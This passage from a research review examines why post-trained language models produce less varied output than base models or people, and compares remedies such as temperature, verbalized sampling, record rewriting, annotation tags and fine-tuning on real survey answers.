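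The effect was much milder in a more realistic experiment. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot queries, with another model supplying the rewards. Two standard methods reduced the average embedding distance between answers from 0.220 to about 0.19. The number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed, falling from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, and the variety of word sequences increased. Reward training can therefore cause a severe collapse in a task with two possible answers without doing so in every task.

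### Whether generative models regress toward the mean

Xie and Xie argue that a model's output inevitably regresses toward the average, because human lives vary without limit, whereas a model has a finite number of parameters and must treat similar situations alike. This argument would apply to base models as well.

This argument is flawed because a simplified model need not have too little variance. A bell curve has only two parameters, but fitting it to data in the standard way reproduces the data's variance exactly. If half of all people answer 1 and the other half answer 5, the fitted curve puts too many answers near 3 but still has the correct variance of 4. The narrow range of incomes that Xie and Xie got from ChatGPT doesn't show that simplification must reduce variance, because the task was to predict incomes rather than sample them.

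Nor does the training of base models favour narrow output. If q is the distribution of the training data and p is the model's, the average loss is

loss = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) is fixed, so the loss is lowest when p equals q. A perfectly fitted model would therefore reproduce the full spread of its training data. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows how strongly this loss penalises missing alternatives. If a kind of answer has a share a in the data and b in the model's output, then

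KL(q‖p) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

For an answer that makes up 20% of the data but 1% of the output, the penalty is at least 0.43 nats. The penalty grows without limit as the answer's share of the output approaches zero.

Real models don't fit their training data perfectly, but the errors can make their output either too varied or not varied enough. The base models that Kang tested wrote less predictable text than people do. Skobelev and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency towards mode collapse, and that the direction of the error depends on the model and dataset.

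Xie and Xie's own explanation partly supports the objection. They write that training makes a model approximate the observed distribution, and that low temperatures and top-k and top-p sampling then narrow its output. Users can change those settings, so this part of the narrowing isn't inherent in the model.

In their second experiment, they had ChatGPT regenerate 2,000 scientific abstracts from increasingly detailed information, starting with only the subject. The results approached the variety of the real abstracts only when ChatGPT was given the complete abstract to polish. Because ChatGPT is a post-trained model, the experiment can't show whether the lower variety is a limit of all generative models or an effect of post-training.

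### Which stage loses the variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from summarising news to writing stories. For each prompt, they collected 16 responses at temperature 0.6 and computed the average distance between their embeddings.

The versions belong to three lines that start from the same base model. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a further 2.2 million examples, which came from more varied sources and included no reasoning. RL-Zero skipped both supervised fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning. The table gives the changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

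| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity in the Think line, but in the Instruct line it raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The example answers therefore probably matter a great deal, since a model that faithfully copies two similar teachers picks up their narrow range.

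DPO removed little diversity from Think, which had little left to lose, but removed much more from Instruct. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Liu that concluded instead that supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity and DPO reduces it. They also cite Hamilton and Mimno to show how specific the influence of training data can be. Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

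The RL-Zero models scored high on variety, but they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and their stories were no better than the base model's. They may have kept their variety partly because training had changed them so little.

Comparing successive versions of one model gives stronger evidence of what training does than comparing unrelated models. Each version continues from an earlier one, so the change between them comes from that stage of training as a whole, including its data, method and length. But the comparison can't show which of these caused the change. Think and Instruct, for example, differed in both their data and their starting points. Karouzos and colleagues write both that the loss of diversity "co-varies with data composition" and that data composition determines it, but their design supports only the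 first statement. Testing the second would require training the same starting model on narrow and on varied data, with all other conditions equal.

### Lost variety that nobody misses

Base models make more mistakes, and different mistakes increase diversity. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated their measurement on six tasks using only the correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss of diversity remained, and on maths problems, 57% to 64% remained. On two programming tests, only 38% and less than 10% remained, so most of the narrowing there came from removing errors.

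Still, the correct answers also became more alike. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers, was 1.7 for the base model's correct answers to school maths problems and 1.3 to 1.6 for most results from the post-trained models. In creative writing, quality clearly improved as diversity fell. A language model judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the average distance between stories fell from 0.54 to about 0.20.

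The narrowing was mostly in meaning. Think's stories were closer together in the embedding space than the base model's, although their word sequences were much more varied, scoring 0.80 against 0.23. A study that measured only word sequences could have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

The loss of diversity was already present in the Think models' trained weights and wasn't caused by their reasoning before answering. When Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip that reasoning, diversity barely changed on nearly every task, although accuracy on school maths fell by 18 percentage points.

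### Simulated people with their own concepts

A varied set of answers may still lack differences between individuals. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In each pair, one model had undergone preference tuning and the other had not. The study simulated groups of people by changing the prompt or the temperature.

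In one test, 150 simulated people chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, and each answered twice. If people have their own associations, one person's two answers to a word should be closer together than answers from different people. The gap between these two distances averaged 15.8 among real people and was far smaller in every model. Preference tuning reduced the models' gap by about 0.5, which was statistically significant but only 3% of the human value, so preference tuning can't explain most of the models' shortfall.

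The other test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method then estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning reduced the models' probability by 0.08 on average. The Gemma models were an exception to the general pattern in both tests, and a few models without preference tuning reached the human level in this one.

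Pairs of simulated people agreed no more often than pairs of real people, and sometimes less often. Their answers therefore varied enough, but mostly because of noise rather than consistent differences between individuals. Measuring only disagreement would not have revealed this.

This comparison uses released models, so it is weak evidence about cause. In most pairs, the model without preference tuning had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, so the results give little evidence about the change from a base model to an assistant. Llama 2, the only base model, gave too many invalid answers to be included in either test. Some pairs also differed in more than preference tuning. Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct, for example, share a base model, but Zephyr isn't a later version of Mistral-Instruct.

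### Where the probabilities go wrong

When asked for a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso in Chile. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study of how token probabilities produce such habits, and distinguishes two errors. A model has poor *order calibration* if it gives some invalid tokens a higher probability than valid ones. It has poor *shape calibration* if its probabilities aren't proportional to the number of valid answers each token can lead to.

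Suppose tokens A, B and C each lead to equally many valid answers, and D leads to none:

| | A | B | C | D (invalid) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well calibrated | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Wrong shape | 90% | 8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong shape and order | 90% | 8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Wrong shape, at temperature 3 | 53% | 24% | 14% | 9% |

In the second row, a program could discard D by keeping only the three most probable tokens, then make their probabilities more even. In the third row, the same rule would keep D and discard C. Raising the temperature, as in the last row, is risky because it makes D more common along with B and C. D's share rises from 0.5% to 9%, and a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens like D.

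Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 14 models on tasks that included some with a known set of valid answers, such as naming a random US state. For this task, they built a filter that was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens were valid. With a suitable temperature, the filter produced only valid answers and spread them evenly. This means the models had ranked valid tokens above invalid ones, and only the probabilities they assigned were wrong. When models had to list random numbers under a limit on their sum, even this filter fell short, which means the ranking was wrong too.

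Valid tokens can rank extremely low in open-ended writing. In one short story that began with "In", the token "Darth" was around rank 35,000 among the possible next tokens, yet it led to a story about Darth Vader's castle that a language model gave full marks. Many tokens ranked above it led to broken sentences. (The judge agreed with people about validity in 81% of cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

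Small errors at each token add up over a whole text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues consider the case where probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next. They prove that, with nearly perfect validity, the effective number of answers is at most about half of all valid ones if the text could branch at one point, and that this limit halves again with each further point. Ten such points would leave about a thousandth. In random-number tests, the trade-off between validity and diversity was also harsher for longer sequences.

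The standard in these tests is an even spread over all valid answers. That suits a prompt asking for a random state or digit, but real stories aren't spread evenly over everything that makes sense. People also rarely begin a story in Darth Vader's castle, so a low probability for "Darth" may be realistic. Poor shape calibration therefore doesn't always mean mode collapse relative to human writing.

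Banayeeanzade and colleagues sampled both base and post-trained models but don't attribute the errors to a particular stage of training. They suggest that pretraining, instruction tuning, preference tuning and safety training may each contribute. Larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better than smaller models did.

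## What prompting, sampling and fine-tuning can repair

Training studies do not show whether a post-trained model has lost its knowledge of rarer answers or still has it but seldom uses it. Attempts at repair help to distinguish these possibilities. If changing the prompt or temperature is enough to produce realistic data, the model must still have the knowledge, but it probably lacked some of it if only new examples help.

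### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature makes a model's probabilities more even but never changes their order. Suppose 50% of people answer A, 30% B and 20% C, while a model answers A 8% of the time, B 90% and C 2%. At temperature 4, the model's percentages become 28%, 52% and 20%. The collision ratio falls from 2.15 to 1.02, so the answers are about as varied as people's. But B is still the most common answer, and A is much too rare.

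Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, tuned the temperature against a real survey. They had GPT-3.5 answer the Bank of England's survey on inflation in the role of its respondents, with prompts that gave each person's demographic traits and recent price rises for food, energy and other goods. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in British inflation, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. These are the results for the current rate of inflation, as respondents perceived it in November 2022:

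| | Average | Standard deviation | Invalid answers | Correlation with the same person's real answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real respondents | 8.7% | 4.8 | | |
| Temperature 0 | 10.8% | 3.8 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 1 | 10.3% | 4.5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Temperature 1.25 | 9.9% | 4.9 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 9.1% | 5.6 | 49 | 0.05 |

No temperature corrected both the average and the spread. The spread was best at 1.25 and the average at 1.5, which had the smallest total error. In a second survey, from February 2023, a temperature of 1.5 gave an average of 9.4% and a standard deviation of 5.0, fairly close to the 8.6% and 4.9 for real people. Part of the improvement in the average may be accidental, because a high temperature makes the listed options more equally likely, and the middle of that list was well below 10%.

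The same setting produced too little variation on other questions. When the question was about inflation five years ahead, the standard deviation at temperature 1.5 was 2.5, compared with 4.8 for real people, a variance ratio of 0.28.

The high temperature also weakened the relations between answers. Real people's expectations for one year and five years ahead had a correlation of 0.50. GPT-3.5's had a correlation of 0.64 at temperature 0 and 0.20 at temperature 1.5, because temperature adds random variation to each answer separately. Because of this and the invalid answers, Anesti and colleagues used temperature 0 for the rest of their analysis, even though it matched the overall distribution less well. Models newer than GPT-3.5 may give fewer invalid answers at high temperatures, but temperature can't correct the order of the answers in any model.

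### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who trace mode collapse to raters' preference for typical text, propose a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model to sample five responses at random from the full distribution and to give each a numeric probability. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 10%, which pushes the model towards rarer ones. The user can keep all five or have a program draw one.

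The method can work even if the collapse remains. Suppose a model always gives its most probable response. It will answer a request for one joke about coffee with the most typical joke, and a request for five with the most typical list, which contains five different jokes. If the prompt also asks for probabilities, the most typical response may be a distribution that resembles the one in the training data.

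In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised the average embedding distance to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of single requests. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One response per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

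Asking for five jokes at once accounted for 93% of the gain, and the probabilities added little. For poems and stories, the probabilities accounted for most of the gain.

Verbalized sampling also gives evidence about the cause of the collapse. After preference tuning, Tulu 3's poems retained 24% of the base model's diversity with single requests and 67% with verbalized sampling. Much of the variety must have survived post-training, since a prompt can't add knowledge that the model lacks. But the researchers didn't have human poems to compare with, so this doesn't show that the restored variety was realistic.

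The test with US states did have a reference distribution. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities, averaged the results of ten trials, and compared them with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The KL divergence was only 0.12, whereas single requests kept returning states such as California and Texas. (If the unit is nats, a divergence of 0.12 still allows up to 24% of the probability to be in the wrong place.)

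A model can match its training corpus and still misrepresent the world. About 12% of Americans live in California, while a uniform random choice among the 50 states would pick it 2% of the time. Its share of state mentions in web text depends on what people write about. A researcher simulating a national sample needs the 12% figure, and one who wants a random state needs 2%. The corpus is the right reference only for testing whether the model has retained the distribution it was trained on.

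A simulation of donations comes closer to a test against reality, using recorded conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. A model played the potential donor, with that person's traits in the prompt, and GPT-4.1 played the persuader. With verbalized sampling, the donor model wrote several possible replies with probabilities at each turn, and a program chose one. This brought the distribution of donations closer to the real one than ordinary prompting did. In the donor role, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on 739 of the real conversations. The simulated replies still had a higher reading level than people's, so verbalized sampling didn't remove all the idealisation.

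It is less clear that the probabilities are necessary. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared verbalized sampling with a simple request to list all possible answers. Their measure, coverage, adds up the quality scores of all the different answers and divides the total by the highest possible one. These are the results after 50 answers:

| | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
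| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple questions, list | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| Simple questions, list with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Open-ended questions, list | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Open-ended questions, list with probabilities | 9.2% | 8.7% |

The open-ended scores are low because the maximum score requires 200 different answers of top quality. The simple list did as well or better in three of the four comparisons. When Liu and colleagues used the original wording of verbalized sampling, the probabilities helped Llama on the simple questions and otherwise made little difference. The simple list still had higher coverage. Most of the benefit in these tests therefore came from asking for many answers at once.

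However, coverage doesn't measure whether each answer has the right share. A list that names every US state once has full coverage but doesn't show how common each state should be. Someone who needs a realistic distribution also needs those shares, and the stated probabilities are one source for them.

Long lists also lower quality. Averaged over 18 models, 50 separate requests produced 13.7 different answers with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10, while requests for full lists produced 27.8 with an average quality of 3.7. Quality fell as the lists went on, and on a second set of questions the listed answers were about a third as long as single ones. Lists are therefore a poor way to generate a thousand detailed patient histories, though they may work for a thousand product names.

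### Rewriting real records

A model that has trouble inventing varied records can start from real ones. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, had a model rewrite records one at a time, removing private or offensive content and keeping the rest. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages from the politics board of 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The same model also wrote 100,000 conversations without using any real messages.

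The researchers measured how much pairs of texts overlapped in their two-word sequences. The average score was 0.0037 for the original messages, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the invented conversations, so the invented texts overlapped about three times as much as the others. On a map of the embeddings, the invented conversations formed several dense clusters, while the rewritten messages covered much the same area as the originals.

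Each rewritten record starts from a different real one, so most of the variety comes from the real data, and the model only has to preserve it. The same model produced narrow data when it had to choose the content itself, which suggests that choosing what to write about is a large part of the problem.

The method produces one record for each real one, so it can't add people whom the original collection missed, or enlarge a small dataset without repeating it. Keeping the variety also doesn't prevent idealisation. Rewriting lowered the messages' average toxicity score from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 of the invented conversations. This reduction was intended, but it makes the rewritten messages unsuitable for simulating how people on that board behave.

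The rewritten records can also expose private details about the people in the original data. In a test on more than 20,000 sentences containing made-up private details, such as identity numbers, the method removed 99% of the details, compared with 53% for a commercial detection service. Missing 1% would still leak many details in a dataset with millions of records. Jiang and colleagues also note that someone may be able to infer private facts by combining documents, which rewriting them one at a time doesn't address.

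### Protecting variety during training

Developers can also try to prevent the narrowing in the first place. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate the choice of what to write about from the writing itself:

1. During the training of the base model, short tags precede each passage of text and describe its topic, setting, characters and similar features. The model learns to predict both the tags and the text.
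2. During fine-tuning, each example answer also has tags, but the model learns only from the answer. Its habits in choosing tags therefore stay much as they were.
3. When someone uses the model, it writes tags first and then an answer that fits them.

The researchers trained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters and had them write stories that began "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, such as its location and genre, and the researchers averaged the entropies of these labels. For the largest model, the average was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the tags, which restored about 85% of the lost entropy. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was almost the same with the tags (62.3%) as without them (62.4%).

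Both unusual steps were necessary. Diversity stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning when the base model had trained without tags, and it fell to 7.01 when the fully trained model wrote without them.

In a further experiment, Springer and colleagues tested whether narrow example answers cause narrow output, which the comparison of Olmo 3 versions couldn't establish. They fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories, each divided equally among 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, the topics in the output were more varied when the examples covered more topics. This effect was much weaker with the tags. Because the researchers controlled the number of topics, the results are good evidence that narrow fine-tuning data causes narrow output.

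The method changes the training of the base model, so someone who uses an existing chatbot can't apply it. It also preserves the base model's variety, whether or not that variety is realistic. If the fine-tuning examples are real survey answers, the model should learn their distribution, and preserving the base model's distribution would be a mistake.

### Fine-tuning on real answers

Skobelev and colleagues tested the most direct remedy, which is to fine-tune a model on answers from the population it should imitate. They first worked out why the result might still be too narrow or too varied. Each run of fine-tuning on a new sample of answers gives a slightly different model. Let pᵢ be the real share of answer i, qᵢ the probability that one run's model gives it, and bᵢ the bias, meaning the average of qᵢ over many runs minus pᵢ. Then

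average C(q) = C(p) + V + Σᵢ bᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ pᵢbᵢ

Here C is the collision probability and V is the variance of qᵢ across runs, summed over all answers. The formula holds because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, and the average of qᵢ is pᵢ + bᵢ, whose square is pᵢ² + bᵢ² + 2pᵢbᵢ.

The variance and the squared bias can only raise the collision probability, which means less variety. The last term, which the researchers call alignment, is positive if the runs favour common answers too much and negative if they favour them too little. In the following example, 70% of people answer A and 30% answer B, and two equally likely runs give different shares of A:

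| Share of A in the two runs | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average collision probability | Collision ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% and 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 50% and 90% | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| 50% and 70% | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 70% and 90% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 1.21 |

In the second row, the runs are correct on average, but their average collision ratio is above 1. Random errors from a small sample can therefore look like mode collapse even if nothing in the training favours typical answers. The third row shows that training can also produce over-dispersion.

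Measuring these terms requires knowing the true probabilities, so Skobelev and colleagues invented two artificial languages and trained 10,000 small models on each. In the first language, models that started from random settings were over-dispersed when trained on the smallest samples, but most of those trained on larger samples showed mode collapse. In the second, the models had already learned to favour common tokens, but even there alignment never accounted for more than 31% of the excess collisions. With 500 training sequences, the collision ratio was about 4.5, mostly because the runs differed so much from one another.

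The next experiment used real answers from the General Social Survey (GSS), the American National Election Studies (ANES) and the World Values Survey (WVS). The researchers fine-tuned four small models, each time adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Each training example was one person's answer to one question, with the person's demographic group in the prompt. The table gives median collision ratios:

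| | GSS, before | ANES, before | WVS, before | GSS, highest during fine-tuning | All three, after all the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.42 | 1.95 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.92 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 1.18 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 2.22 | 0.99–1.02 |

After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Qwen3.5-2B began with almost the right amount of variety, but smaller samples made it worse, and its ratio on the GSS rose to 2.22 before it recovered. Random error from small samples could explain this, but the researchers ran each fine-tuning only once, so they couldn't separate the terms of the formula.

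The GSS data covered 376 questions, so 3,000 examples amount to about eight answers per question, far too few to learn each group's answers to each question from scratch. The models probably already contained much of the information about the answers and mainly had to learn how widely to spread their probabilities. Learning the correct shares took more data. The median total variation distance kept falling as the data grew, from between 0.32 and 0.76 at the start to between 0.06 and 0.11 with all the data.

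Skobelev and colleagues compared the models with respondents whose answers they hadn't used for training or for deciding when to stop training. The median ratios were between 1.03 and 1.08, so the improvement wasn't just memorisation of particular people.

The last experiment used the programming problems, on which the Qwen models were at first too varied and the Gemma models not varied enough. Fine-tuning on accepted human solutions moved all four models closer to a ratio of 1. This is the clearest evidence that ordinary fine-tuning pulls a model towards its examples, whether it starts with too much variety or too little. Only adding variety, for example with a higher temperature, would have moved the Qwen models further from 1.

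The four models in these experiments have between 2 and 4 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the largest chatbots need the same amount of data. The collision ratio also applies to only one question at a time. Huang, Li and Shao's fine-tuned model matched the share of each answer but gave almost unrelated answers to related questions, and training on single answers could have the same effect here. Later preference tuning could also narrow the output again, because it trains the model towards a different distribution.

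The method's most serious limit is that it needs the data many users hope to replace. Collecting 3,000 answers may cost little, since 100 people answering 30 questions would provide them, but someone still has to run the survey. The tests on new respondents also don't show how a model would do on a new question. Preliminary evidence from SSDataBench is encouraging on this point. Skobelev and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 1,000 records made a model's data more realistic on surveys it hadn't trained on.

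### Whether more varied data trains better models

Generated data meant for training is tested by how well the resulting model works. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) created seven levels of diversity for two tasks, answering questions about long stories and completing short ones. They varied the questions by replacing some with paraphrases of others, and the short stories by changing the number of topics in the prompts. They then fine-tuned models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted real answers and endings.

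Models trained only on generated data generally did better when the data was more varied, but they always did worse than models trained on the same amount of real data, even when the generated stories were more varied than the real ones. Replacing just 10% of a real dataset with generated data also made the results worse.

Adding generated data to about 2,200 real questions helped, and the less varied additions helped more. However, the model with 1 billion parameters got worse once generated data reached about 80% of the total. With 2,000 real stories, performance declined as the share of generated stories grew. Zhu and colleagues conclude that moderately varied data helps when real examples are scarce and the generated data has a similar distribution to the real data.

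The evidence for preferring moderate diversity is fairly weak, because no single level was best throughout. In the stories, the distance from the real data also rose with diversity, from a KL divergence of 2.45 at the lowest diversity level to 3.02 at the highest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of too much variety from that of the wrong kind.

More variety had a clearer benefit in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write sets of 1,000 competition problems, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned three small models on the solutions. The table gives the average accuracy on three standard tests:

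| How the models wrote the problems | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% |
| One problem per request | 30.6% |
| Five per request | 34.3% |
| Five per request, with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five at a time over several turns, with probabilities | 37.5% |

Problems from single requests made the models worse than no fine-tuning at all, while the more varied sets improved them.

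The two studies measure success differently, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues measured how well a model predicts real text, and that score gets worse if the training data differs from the real distribution in any way. The other study counted correct answers on a maths test, and a set of problems can teach useful methods even if nobody would set them in the same proportions. The prompts may also have changed how difficult the problems were, so variety may not be the only reason for the higher scores.
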